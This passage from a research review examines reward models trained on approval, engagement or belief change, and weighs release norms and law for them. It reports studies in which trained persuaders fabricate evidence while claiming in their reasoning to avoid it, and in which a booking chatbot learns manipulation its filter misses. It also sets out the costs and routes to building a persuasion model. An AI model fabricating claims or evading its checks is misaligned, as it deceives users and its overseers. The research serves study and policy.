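An approval model trained on paid raters is less useful for such targeting. The chatbot usually has no information about the rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But when raters hold their own conversations with the chatbot, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, it can adapt to what they write.

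### Were the listeners just gullible?

If language models are easier to fool than people, a model trained to persuade them will learn to lie more than one trained to persuade people. There is good evidence that language models are poor substitutes for people.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* compared six persuaders. Five were leading models making real arguments, and the sixth only repeated in every message that the claim under debate was true (or false). The sixth ranked first against one kind of simulated listener built from ordinary language models and second against another. It ranked last against a listener that updated its beliefs by explicit probability rules. The paper warns that training against an unrealistic listener can favour the wrong strategies.

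Language models are also easily argued out of correct answers. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered 56% of a set of exam questions correctly, but only 27% after three rounds of misleading arguments. Newer models may be harder to mislead.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared the arguments that changed people's minds with those that language models judged persuasive. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. A juror with that bias would be easily persuaded by invented handwriting experts and bank records, and the trained Qwen3-8B produced both.

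The rules of the Old Bailey game also made lies harder to detect. The juror's instructions said the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that whatever it revealed "is always true". No defence lawyer could object, and the juror couldn't ask to see the confession. A rational juror who accepted those instructions would have convicted too. So this experiment measures what a persuader learns when nobody can catch it lying, not how gullible the juror is. In *Moloch's Bargain* the audience had no source to check either.

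People outside a courtroom can look things up, hear the other side and remember who misled them, so training on their reactions might punish some lies. The evidence from human experiments is mixed. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, selecting replies by predicted belief shift made the Llama models slightly less accurate, but it caused nothing close to a sixfold rise in fabrication. But people given three minutes to check a long passage accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned to invent plausible evidence through approval training.

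Gullible listeners also can't be the whole explanation, because models mislead even when it doesn't get them a better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models haggled over cheap goods such as rice and soap. When only one side knew both sides' limits, a judge model rated that side's honesty at about 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means keeping quiet without lying. Yet the better-informed side got the worse deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, buyers who didn't know the seller's limit captured 70% of the available gain. Reinforcement learning on profit then made the bargainers more successful and less honest. The reward in that training was profit rather than a listener's stated belief, though the other party was still a language model.

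The direction of the effect is probably real, but its size in the Old Bailey experiment is probably exaggerated. However, an operator who trains a persuader cheaply will probably use simulated listeners, and the model will keep the habits it learned when it talks to people. As El and Zou point out, when the customer is an AI agent shopping for someone, a simulated audience is reasonably similar to the real one.

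### Which remedies worked?

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutor honest, testing each against the stubborn juror. The simplest was to list the 31 acceptable and 11 forbidden strategies in the prosecutor's instructions. This reduced the number of unfair strategies per trial by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B before any reinforcement learning.

Adding clean demonstrations helped more. The researchers generated arguments for 200 trials, kept the 614 that used no unfair strategy, and trained the prosecutor to imitate them. With demonstrations written by GPT-5.4-mini, the reduction was 45% for Qwen3-4B and 16% for Qwen3-8B.

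Neither measure kept working once the researchers trained the prosecutor on belief shift alone. It quickly returned to unfair strategies, though the models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less than the others. In one trial, the prosecutor listed the forbidden strategies in its private reasoning and wrote that it would avoid them, but its argument then cited a dated threatening letter that wasn't in the evidence.

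Penalties worked better because they changed the reward itself. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of unfair strategy that a checking model found in the prosecutor's arguments. The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so three kinds of unfair strategy cancel out even the largest possible gain. The table shows the effect of 200 steps of training with the penalty.

| Preparation before penalty training | Model | Unfair strategies per trial | Belief shift |
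|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Written rules | Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Written rules and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Qwen3-4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Written rules and GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | Qwen3-8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Combining all three measures gave the best results, comparable with those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 on the same task. In the case of the sailor's clothes, the Qwen3-4B prosecutor trained this way argued from the constable's testimony and the men's false denials, and by the second round the juror was 82% sure of guilt. But these models were still less persuasive than those trained on belief shift alone, without the written rules. That training had raised belief shift by 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B, so a persuader who cares only about winning has a reason to leave the penalty out.

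Teaching the prosecutor to recognise fabrications did not reliably make it behave better. Wei and colleagues gave it extra training on telling real evidence from invented evidence, including real items with one detail changed. It became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used about as many unfair strategies as before. The penalty made the prosecutor behave better without making it much better at spotting fabrications. This suggests that the prosecutor needed an incentive to avoid false claims more than it needed help recognising them.

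A penalty can only discourage what the checker detects. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, it reduced coercive language more than distortion of the facts. The penalty also applied only once per kind of strategy, so a prosecutor that had already invented one witness received no further penalty for inventing a second. Williams and colleagues ran into a worse version of this problem when they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Their booking chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples, though it did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests.

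The same model acted as juror, supplied the penalties and judged the final results, so the prosecutor might have learned what that model fails to detect. Two checks reduce this concern. The improvement held with a different model as juror, and human reviewers agreed with 95% of the checking model's verdicts on 30 sets of arguments, some from penalty-trained prosecutors. However, the reviewers saw the verdicts before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement.

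Outside the courtroom game, the hardest part of penalising false claims would be checking them. Wei and colleagues found that a language model couldn't reliably spot fabricated evidence unless it compared each claim with the numbered list for the case. Nobody has such a list for a debate about a congestion charge, so a developer would need a fact-checker that could keep up with thousands of training conversations.

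## What does publishing a preference model add to what anyone can already do?

A published reward model adds to the risk only if it lets operators do something they couldn't already do at a similar cost. An operator who wants persuasive or engaging text has at least five options, two of which don't use a specially trained reward model.

| Route | Data needed | Cost and skill | Evidence that it works |
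|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt a strong chatbot | None | Very low | Strong for belief change, from experiments on people |
| Use a language model as judge or simulated audience | Descriptions of the audience | Low, or moderate if the operator also trains a chatbot | Good in simulations, thin with people |
| Download an approval model | None | Low | No direct test for belief change |
| Download an engagement model | None, if the product is similar | Low | Good on the app it came from, doubtful elsewhere |
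| Train a belief-change model | Tens of thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after | Probably over £100,000, plus survey and training skills | Clear gain for open models, small gain for commercial ones |

### Prompting and model choice

Prompting a chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence is the easiest way to make it more persuasive, and one of the most effective. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, this prompt added 2.29 points of belief shift compared with simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. Their belief-change reward model added 2.32 points to the Llama chatbots. The prompt is a single published paragraph that tells the chatbot to lead with its most compelling evidence, prefer facts the person is unlikely to know, and answer common misconceptions, whereas the reward model took 56,283 conversations to train. An operator could probably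 combine the two gains, because the reward model chose among replies that all followed the same prompt.

The choice of chatbot matters even more. GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points without a reward model in the third experiment, while Llama 3.1 8B moved them by about 9 points with one in the second. A belief-change model is therefore most valuable to someone who can't use the best commercial chatbots or doesn't want to leave records with the companies that run them. Refusals are a minor obstacle for ordinary political topics, since the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' first experiment complied with every request to persuade. But a company can close a user's account, a risk that running a model on a laptop avoids.

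### A language model as judge or audience

An operator can also ask an ordinary language model which of several drafts would persuade best. Shen and colleagues published the prompts they used to predict belief shifts, and GPT-4o, with no special training, made predictions that correlated with the real shifts at 0.46. Anyone who copies the prompts has a rough belief-change model. It would probably be worse at choosing between replies to the same person, since much of the correlation may come from differences between people and topics.

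It isn't clear how much better a trained belief-change model would be. Hackenburg and colleagues compared replies chosen by their fine-tuned GPT-4o with unselected replies, but not with replies that an ordinary GPT-4o had chosen for persuasiveness. Some of the 2.32 points might therefore be available without training on the 56,283 conversations.

Simulated audiences are also cheap. For each task, El and Zou needed only 1,024 existing texts, such as product descriptions, and 20,480 choices made by GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, while simulating people. They then trained 8-billion-parameter chatbots for one pass through the data, adjusting only a small set of added weights. A single rented graphics processor should be enough. Real people chose the trained chatbot's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, a modest gain.

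### Downloading a finished score

Approval models are free and don't require an account, and the smallest ones run on a laptop. But a general-purpose judge is more flexible, because an operator can describe the audience, the desired conclusion and the kind of argument to look for. An approval model responds less predictably to such instructions, although Sharma and colleagues steered one with a note at the start of the conversation.

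Approval models may also be poor at ranking drafts that differ mainly in style. Xu and colleagues cite a benchmark of subjective writing on which standard reward models picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark didn't measure persuasion, but if a campaign has already told its chatbot to argue for a congestion charge, the drafts will often differ mainly in tone and emphasis.

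A downloaded engagement model is more likely to help a small company whose product resembles the one the model came from, such as the app behind Chai's released models. It is riskier for anyone else, because what people find engaging depends heavily on the setting. In Xu and colleagues' interactive stories, the best predictor got 38.9% of choices right when given the player's earlier choices in the same game. When given only choices from other games, it got 29.1% right, not far above the 25.4% for random guessing.

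### What would a belief-change model cost?

The main expense is paying people to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a fixed fee, and the average persuasive conversation lasted nine minutes. The estimate below assumes pay of £9 an hour, six extra minutes for questionnaires, and a recruitment charge of one-third of the pay.

- **Conversations alone:** 56,283 × 9 minutes = 8,442 hours, which costs about £76,000.
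- **With questionnaires:** 56,283 × 15 minutes = 14,071 hours, which costs about £127,000.
- **With the recruitment charge:** £127,000 × 4/3 = about £169,000.

At £6 an hour the total would be about £113,000, and at £12 about £225,000. The operator would also need staff to build the chat interface, write the questions and prepare the data. The training needs no special hardware, since Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. All three of their experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025, so recruitment doesn't take years.

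This is too expensive for most individuals, but a large campaign could easily afford it. A trial with 2,000 conversations would cost only about £6,000 on the same assumptions, but it might produce nothing useful, because Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and measurements of belief change are noisy.

A company with a popular chatbot wouldn't need to pay participants, because it could ask some users for their opinion before and after a conversation they were having anyway. Groups with neither users nor a research budget would therefore save the most by using a published belief-change model.

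### Why labelled data can amount to a model

A developer needs an existing language model, a training recipe and labelled examples to make a reward model. Suitable models and recipes are public, so often only the labelled examples are missing. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, used Anthropic's published labelled comparisons to build a simple predictor that performed comparably to a large approval model.

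Anyone who can run a reward model can score a large collection of texts and train a copy on the scores. Keeping the weights private therefore gives only partial protection if a website offers unlimited scoring.

Publishing a dataset can enable more uses than publishing a finished model, because people can choose what to train a model to predict. The conversation dataset from Hackenburg and colleagues records opinion changes, participants' ratings and how long people kept talking, so it could be used to train a model of belief change, approval or engagement.

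Xu and colleagues describe how to turn players' choices into training data. A player who picks one of four options prefers it to the other three, so each choice gives three pairs of a preferred and a rejected option. The 44,226 choices in their data would give about 133,000 pairs, which a developer could use to train a standard reward model.

A large dataset doesn't guarantee a good model, though. When Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to predict choices from the story and the options, it was right 30.0% of the time, less than five percentage points better than random guessing. Their best predictor reached 37.7% by using records of which players had picked which options. That predictor would be little help in scoring a new story, because no player would have chosen anything in it yet.

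### What did the persuasion researchers release?

The four projects that come closest to supplying a persuasion or engagement target released very different things.

| Project | Text | Opinions or choices | Code and prompts | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments | Conversations withheld | Summary data | Analysis code and persuasion prompts | None listed |
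| Shen and colleagues' PUPPET | 1,035 conversations | Beliefs before and after | Chatbot and prediction prompts | None, as they only prompted existing models |
| Xu and colleagues' Rushes | Story options | 44,226 choices | Story-generation code and prompts | None listed |
| El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* | Drawn from existing datasets | Simulated, not human | Simulation environments | None listed |

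None of them lists a finished reward model among its releases. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs through OpenAI's service, so the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers and the team could not publish them.

Withholding the conversations is the more important barrier to rebuilding that model. The text would be more useful than the opinion scores, because a language model could estimate missing scores from the text, but a model can't learn which words persuade from scores alone. The team withheld the conversations to protect participants' privacy, and the barrier to misuse is a side effect.

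PUPPET has both text and scores, and although it is probably too small to train a good belief-change model from scratch, it is large enough to test one. With 1,035 people, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.46 is about 0.05, so an operator could use PUPPET to find out which of several cheap judges best predicts how real people's beliefs change. A researcher could use it in the same way to check whether simulated listeners are realistic.

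El and Zou released a different part of the process, environments in which an operator can train a model against simulated customers, voters and social media users. With these and the training settings in their paper, someone could repeat the work without their trained weights.

Other persuasion data are already public, though what is released can range from a table of results to nearly everything a developer would need. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, posted the raw results of an earlier experiment and the messages written by GPT-4 and political communication experts. These are single messages, so they would be less useful for training a model to choose replies in a conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also posted data from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*.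 Their data-only correction archive contains de-identified tables but no raw survey exports or code.

Such data don't guarantee a more persuasive chatbot. Dalmiere and colleagues gained almost nothing from preference pairs taken from an earlier Anthropic study.

### What outsiders learned from open models and data

Much of what researchers know about the faults of approval models comes from files that anyone can download. Outsiders used public reward models to discover that these models reward jargon and give some gibberish high scores, and researchers at Meta used Anthropic's published votes to test whether raters favour agreement.

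Some of this work needed only the scores, but some needed the weights. For example, Fein and colleagues' method for removing the penalty on hedged answers edits the reward model's internal state. Publishing a model can also lead directly to repairs, as it did when Bukharin and colleagues retrained a reward model on bad replies it had overrated.

Outsiders had no such access when OpenAI released its sycophantic update. They could see that the chatbot flattered people, but only OpenAI could retrain it leaving out the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, to measure how much those votes had contributed.

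Publishing a reward model also helps people who want to exploit its faults. For approval models, however, this mainly harms developers who rely on the score, because a string of symbols that gets an undeserved high score won't persuade a voter.

### Using a persuasion score for protection

A developer can use a belief-change model to discourage persuasion by subtracting its prediction from the reward:

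reward = approval score − λ × size of predicted belief shift

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a balanced reply about the congestion charge has an approval score of 1.7 and a predicted shift of 1 point, while a one-sided reply has a score of 1.8 and a predicted shift of 6. With λ at 0.1, the balanced reply earns 1.6 and the one-sided reply earns 1.2. Approval alone would have favoured the one-sided reply. (The numbers are invented.)

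The penalty applies to good influence as well as bad. A chatbot that talked someone out of a conspiracy theory would lose points for succeeding. The method therefore suits subjects on which the developer wants the chatbot to stay neutral. On other subjects, the developer would need to combine it with checks for false claims or hidden aims.

Shen and colleagues propose using belief predictions to audit how far a chatbot moves its users' beliefs. GPT-4o's predictions missed individual ratings by about 14 points on average, but averaging over 1,000 conversations would reduce the random error to about 0.6 points. GPT-4o also underestimated belief shifts by about 1.3 points, though much of that should cancel out if an auditor uses it to compare two versions of a chatbot.

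A weak score may therefore help auditors more than persuaders. An auditor can average scores across thousands of users, while a persuader has to rank several replies to the same person, where the predictions are probably least reliable. GPT-4o's predictions of belief shifts were also most accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim and a profile of the user. When the chatbot had a profile and a beneficial aim, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. These figures are uncertain because each version of the chatbot had only about 170 participants, but if the pattern holds, it would help an auditor looking for harmful influence.

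A persuader can train against a public detector. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned forms of manipulation that their filter was less likely to catch. An auditor who publishes one detector may therefore need a second that outsiders can't query.

### How the added risk differs

Publishing one more approval model adds very little to what an operator can already do to persuade people. Many are already public, and an operator can get more from a good prompt, a better chatbot or a language-model judge. This could change if an experiment found that some approval model was unusually good at picking the replies that change minds.

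Publishing an engagement model adds more, but mainly for companies with similar products and too few users to collect their own data. Large companies already have better data about their own users. The likely harm is that people spend longer on an app than they would like, not that they adopt someone else's opinions. Releasing a model trained on behaviour from a general-purpose assistant with hundreds of millions of users would be more serious, because outsiders have no cheap way to reproduce those data.

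Publishing a belief-change model trained on human data would add the most. It would spare an operator a survey that probably costs over £100,000, and the operator could run the model privately with an open chatbot. It would also make heavy reinforcement learning to maximise predicted belief change much easier. Hackenburg and colleagues used their model only to select replies, so such training could achieve more than 2.32 points, though overoptimisation might limit the gain. Releasing the conversations with their opinion scores would carry nearly the same risk, since a competent developer could train the model from them. Neither release would help a persuader get people to start the conversation.

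## What norms should govern the release of preference models?

No law or conference policy appears to single out reward models, so developers who release one follow general rules for AI research. They fill in a conference checklist and choose a licence. Most legal duties arise later, when a company releases a finished chatbot or recommender to the public. This arrangement works fairly well for ordinary approval models but does not adequately cover models trained on engagement or belief change.

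### What conference checklists ask

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. The checklist includes a question about safeguards for any released data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. The guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main language-processing conferences, also mentions monitoring for misuse and gated release, where only approved people get the model.

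Several reward-model papers answer "not applicable" to the safeguards question. Ye and colleagues give this answer for their method of making reward models rely less on shortcuts such as length and flattery. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives it for a reward model that adapts to one person's taste. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) gives it for a method that separates shared preferences from individual ones, and *MTRec* (2025) gives it for using a reward model to recommend videos.

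The answers look careless until one checks what each team released.

| Paper | Released | Reason for "not applicable" |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Code | The paper poses no such risks |
| Barreto and colleagues | Existing replies scored by eight public reward models | The paper poses no such risks |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Code, synthetic preferences and fitted reward directions | No language model, image generator or scraped data |
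| *MTRec* | Nothing at first, with code promised later | No high-risk data or models released |

These answers are mostly defensible. Someone could train a copy of a reward model on Barreto and colleagues' scores, but the eight models that produced those scores were already free to download.

The fitted directions are a less obvious case. The reward model that Eldagla and colleagues started from turns a text into 4,096 numbers, then combines them into a score using one weight for each. A "direction" is a new set of those weights, and anyone who adds it to the public language model that the reward model is built on has a new reward model. In one test on Community Alignment, the new direction picked the preferred reply 70.5% of the time, up from 63.6% for the original. It would take up about 16 kilobytes at ordinary precision. This direction predicts approval, so it adds little risk. But a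 team could publish a model that predicts belief change in the same form and truthfully say that it had released no language model.

The safeguards question also applies only to what a team releases, so it leaves out systems that a team builds and keeps private. The *MTRec* team tested its system on a commercial short-video platform, where average viewing time rose by 7% over a week. A separate checklist question covers harm to society, and under its guidelines researchers should point out any direct path to harmful uses. The team answered "not applicable" to this question too, because the work concerned technical foundations.

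The paper aimed to serve viewers better. It notes that people click on headlines and then regret it, and its reward model is designed to infer how satisfied they were. But the model assumes that people act to maximise their own satisfaction, so someone who keeps watching out of habit may look satisfied. The live test measured viewing time, which can't distinguish satisfaction from habit.

### What licences forbid

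Xu and colleagues took more care with Rushes, their dataset of players' story choices. They asked players for consent, replaced account names with scrambled codes, and condemned any use of the data for manipulation. Their licence prohibits malicious use.

It is hard to say what that clause rules out. A games company that used the data to keep teenagers playing past midnight would probably call that good design. Even a clear breach would be hard to detect, because nobody can tell from a finished game which data its developer used to train a reward model. The clause won't stop a covert influence operation, though it may deter companies that take legal advice.

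The licences of open reward models vary. According to Eldagla and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is covered by both Skywork's community licence and Meta's terms for the underlying Llama model. Meta's terms forbid using Llama to create disinformation, but not honest persuasion. NVIDIA allows commercial use of its large reward model. Chai's engagement models have a stricter licence, but it forbids making money from the models rather than using them to manipulate people, so a government might be able to use one for propaganda without breaking the licence.

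Data licences differ too. Community Alignment's licence allows any use that credits the source. PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, has the same terms for the prompts people wrote but forbids commercial use of the chatbot replies. Developers usually describe a release in a model card, a page of documentation that accompanies the download. Nobody appears to have compared a published approval model's scores with measured changes in belief, so developers cannot yet state in the card how persuasive the model's preferred responses are.

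### Which laws reach a reward model?

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, hosts the text of Article 5, which forbids selling, deploying or using certain AI systems. The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, stresses that the conditions for the manipulation ban are cumulative:

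- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the manipulation ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for reward models because reinforcement learning can produce a deceptive tactic that no engineer asked for.

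Both bans have applied since February 2025. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The amendments added bans on AI that creates intimate images without consent and on AI that creates sexual abuse imagery. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026 and the older ones remain in force, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) from the law firm Abreu Advogados.

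A chatbot that invented past returns to push savers into ruinous investments would probably fall under the manipulation ban, but one that used accurate evidence to change opinions on a congestion charge would not. Publishing a reward model probably falls outside the ban, even if the model predicts belief change, because a reward model on its own uses no technique on anyone. This is an interpretation of the wording, not a court ruling. But if a company uses a reward model inside a chatbot to choose replies, the ban applies to the chatbot as a whole.

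The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The chapter's drafters expected it to cover only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

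Most open reward models fall far below that threshold. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7 × 10^23 operations, or about a fourteenth of the threshold. Turning it into a reward model adds little computation. A small team could therefore publish a belief-change model without any duty under the code. However, the code directs signatories to take account of other software that might be combined with their model, so a signatory that planned to let a belief-change model choose its chatbot's replies should arguably assess the two together.

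Leading developers have also made their own rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would instead address it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

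Both companies' policies cover their own models and services, not files that other people publish. OpenAI's rules can still affect an outside reward model if someone trains it on OpenAI's servers, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. An evaluator who tests a chatbot alone against DeepMind's threshold may underestimate what it can do when a belief-change model picks its replies, though the measured difference was small for commercial chatbots.

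California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with heavy use. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part. The law therefore doesn't stop developers from training companion chatbots on an engagement score.

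### Say what the label measured

These rules rarely apply to a reward model before someone deploys it, so the remaining option is for developers, conferences and hosting sites to adopt norms for release. Some of the ideas below come from published work. Conference checklists already mention documentation and gated access, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) calls for independent audits and preference models that people can inspect. Bai et al. (2022) argued for publishing alignment data. The specific rules for engagement and belief-change models are original suggestions, based on the evidence in earlier sections.

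The simplest norm would be for developers to state exactly what the training labels recorded and who supplied them. NeurIPS already asks researchers to document how they trained a released model and what its limitations are. A reward model's card should also include the question raters answered or the behaviour the developer logged. Developers should report how many people took part, whether those people were judging replies to their own messages, and how many labels came from other AI models.

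The word "preference" hides these differences. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, Meta's annotators compared pairs of replies, but Meta asked them which reply was more engaging. A user who downloaded the resulting models might reasonably assume they measured the same thing. *MTRec*'s "mental reward" also sounds like a measurement of satisfaction, though the team inferred it entirely from behaviour.

The number of raters matters as well as the number of comparisons. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on how far a reward model's error in training can differ from its error on the wider population. If the number of raters is fixed, this limit stays above zero however many comparisons each person makes. For a fixed total of comparisons, the limit is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. The part of the limit caused by differences between people is roughly inversely proportional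 to the square root of the number of raters, so it would be about 14 times larger for 100,000 comparisons from 50 people than for 100,000 from 10,000 people.

Disclosure could also help the wrong people, since noting on a model's card that it predicts changes in political opinion advertises it to campaigns. However, a serious persuader could find this out by testing the model, while a developer looking for a helpfulness score might not think to check. Companies may have a stronger objection, because detailed labelling instructions are costly to develop and competitors would copy them. A short description of the question labellers were asked would reveal much less.

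Nobody can tell from a model's weights what question its raters were asked, so enforcement would depend partly on developers' honesty. A site such as Hugging Face could refuse to list a reward model until its developer had filled in the relevant fields. Outsiders could then compare those entries with the model's behaviour. For example, if a supposed helpfulness model consistently gave higher scores to replies that ended with a teasing question, they could ask the developer why.

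### Test for belief change before release

Before publishing a reward model, a developer could run a randomised experiment to test whether it helps a chatbot persuade people. This suggestion is original, though Shen and colleagues have proposed a related audit for finished chatbots.

The comparison group should talk to a chatbot that uses an ordinary language model to pick the most convincing replies. Anyone can already build one, so the difference between the groups would measure what the release adds. Two groups of 1,700 people are usually enough to detect a gain of 1.5 points, and at about £3 per conversation the study would cost about £10,000.

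An easier first check would be to score the conversations in PUPPET and see whether high scores go with large belief shifts. The result would only be suggestive, because differences between people and topics could create or hide a correlation.

The most serious problem is that persuaders could use published results to choose which model to download. A campaign with a league table of 50 reward models ranked by persuasive gain would not need to test them itself. Developers could partly avoid this by testing before release and publishing only that a model had stayed below an agreed limit, but they would still have to choose the limit. One reference is the 2.29-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues got from a freely available prompt, but this isn't obviously a safe limit, because a persuader could probably add the reward model's gain to the prompt's.

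Passing the test would also prove less than it seems. The test would use best-of-n selection, while a determined operator might use reinforcement learning, which can change a chatbot's behaviour much more. A developer who wanted to pass could also choose topics on which people rarely change their minds, or a chatbot that writes 12 nearly identical replies. To prevent this, an independent body would need to set the chatbot, topics and number of candidate replies in advance.

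For a student publishing a small approval model, the full test, at £10,000, may cost far more than the training. Release norms could reasonably require it only for belief-change models and for approval models much more accurate than those already available.

### Apply the same rule to the data

Restricting a belief-change model would achieve little if its developer could still publish the labelled conversations, because a competent team could use them to train the model again. The NeurIPS safeguards question already mentions both data and models. We suggest treating a large set of conversations with belief measurements as carefully as the model it could produce. The same should apply to small files of fitted weights, such as Eldagla and colleagues' directions, if they predict belief change.

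Withholding real conversations would make some research harder. Researchers need them to check whether simulated listeners behave like people, and other scientists need data to check published results. Hackenburg and colleagues published code and summary data without the conversations, which is a workable compromise because others can still check much of the statistical work.

Small datasets such as PUPPET could stay open. Nobody has measured how the quality of a belief-change model grows with the amount of data, so any size limit would be partly arbitrary. Separate releases could also easily add up to more than the limit without anyone intending it. If ten universities each published 5,000 conversations, the total would nearly match the 56,283 that Hackenburg and colleagues used. Different questions and rating scales would make the collections harder to combine, but a capable developer could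 probably manage it.

Enforcement is harder for data than for models, because a dataset can contain much of the same information as a persuasion dataset without looking like one. A customer-service log with a satisfaction question at the start and end is an example. People may also keep copies of a public dataset even if the original disappears.

### Give auditors averages, not the model

Researchers and regulators have good reasons to use belief-change models, for example to check whether a chatbot pushes its users towards a political party. The checklists already include gated release as a way to reduce misuse. Gated release of a belief-change model would let approved researchers use it but not download it.

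Auditors who can see a preference model's score for every reply can use the scores to choose persuasive replies or train a copy of the model. But auditors mainly need averages, so the model's host could accept batches of 1,000 conversations and return only the average score for each batch. Someone trying to copy the model would then get one number for every 1,000 conversations.

A user could still work out the score of a single conversation by submitting a batch of 1,000 copies of it, or by changing one conversation in an otherwise identical batch and comparing the results. To guard against this, the host would need to reject repeated text, limit the number of batches and add a little random noise. Some research, such as finding out why a belief-change model favours a certain argument, would need supervised access to individual scores and perhaps the weights.

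A more political objection is that gated access leaves a powerful tool with whoever decides who gets access. A company could refuse its critics while keeping full use of the model itself, and a government could approve its friends. An independent body with published criteria and a right of appeal would be fairer, but someone has to pay for it and decide whether, for instance, a political scientist who advises a party counts as a researcher. Signed agreements would help prevent careless sharing, but they wouldn't stop an approved user from leaking the weights anonymously.

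### Keep general approval models open

The case for releasing ordinary approval models openly is stronger than the case for restricting them. They probably help persuaders little more than a good prompt would, and outsiders have used them to find faults that affect many chatbots.

Eldagla and colleagues give a recent example. They examined the public code for LoRe, a published method for personalising reward models, because they wanted to compare it with their own method. The code stored each preferred reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. The reward model could therefore identify the preferred reply by the absence of brackets. After the team corrected this, accuracy on new examples fell from about 98% to about 59%. If the code had not been public, other researchers might have believed the higher figure.

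A serious disadvantage of openness is that nobody can recall a published model. If an experiment next year found that an approval model was excellent at choosing persuasive replies, thousands of people might already have it. Restricting the next ordinary model would do little about that, because so many similar ones are public. The case for restriction is stronger for a model that differs from those in an important way, such as one trained on votes from hundreds of millions of chatbot users.

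An exemption for "general approval models" would also tempt developers to use the name loosely. The exemption should therefore depend on what raters were asked, and wouldn't work without the disclosure norm.

### Do personalised models need stricter rules?

Gârbacea supports personalised AI but warns that a model with information about a user's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could find the arguments most likely to persuade that person. It might also gradually make the user's preferences more profitable, and satisfying them could then be presented as serving the user. Gârbacea proposes that systems should adapt freely to people's taste in style and format, have safeguards for value-laden topics and vulnerable people, and never adapt facts or safety information. Users should also be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them.

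Barreto and colleagues see a risk of flattery and echo chambers, but think that best-of-n selection limits it. If the chatbot writes only accurate and ethical replies, a personal reward model can only select among those, so it mostly affects things like style. This argument is reasonable for selection but weaker for reinforcement learning, which changes what the chatbot writes. Accurate replies can also differ in which facts they leave out.

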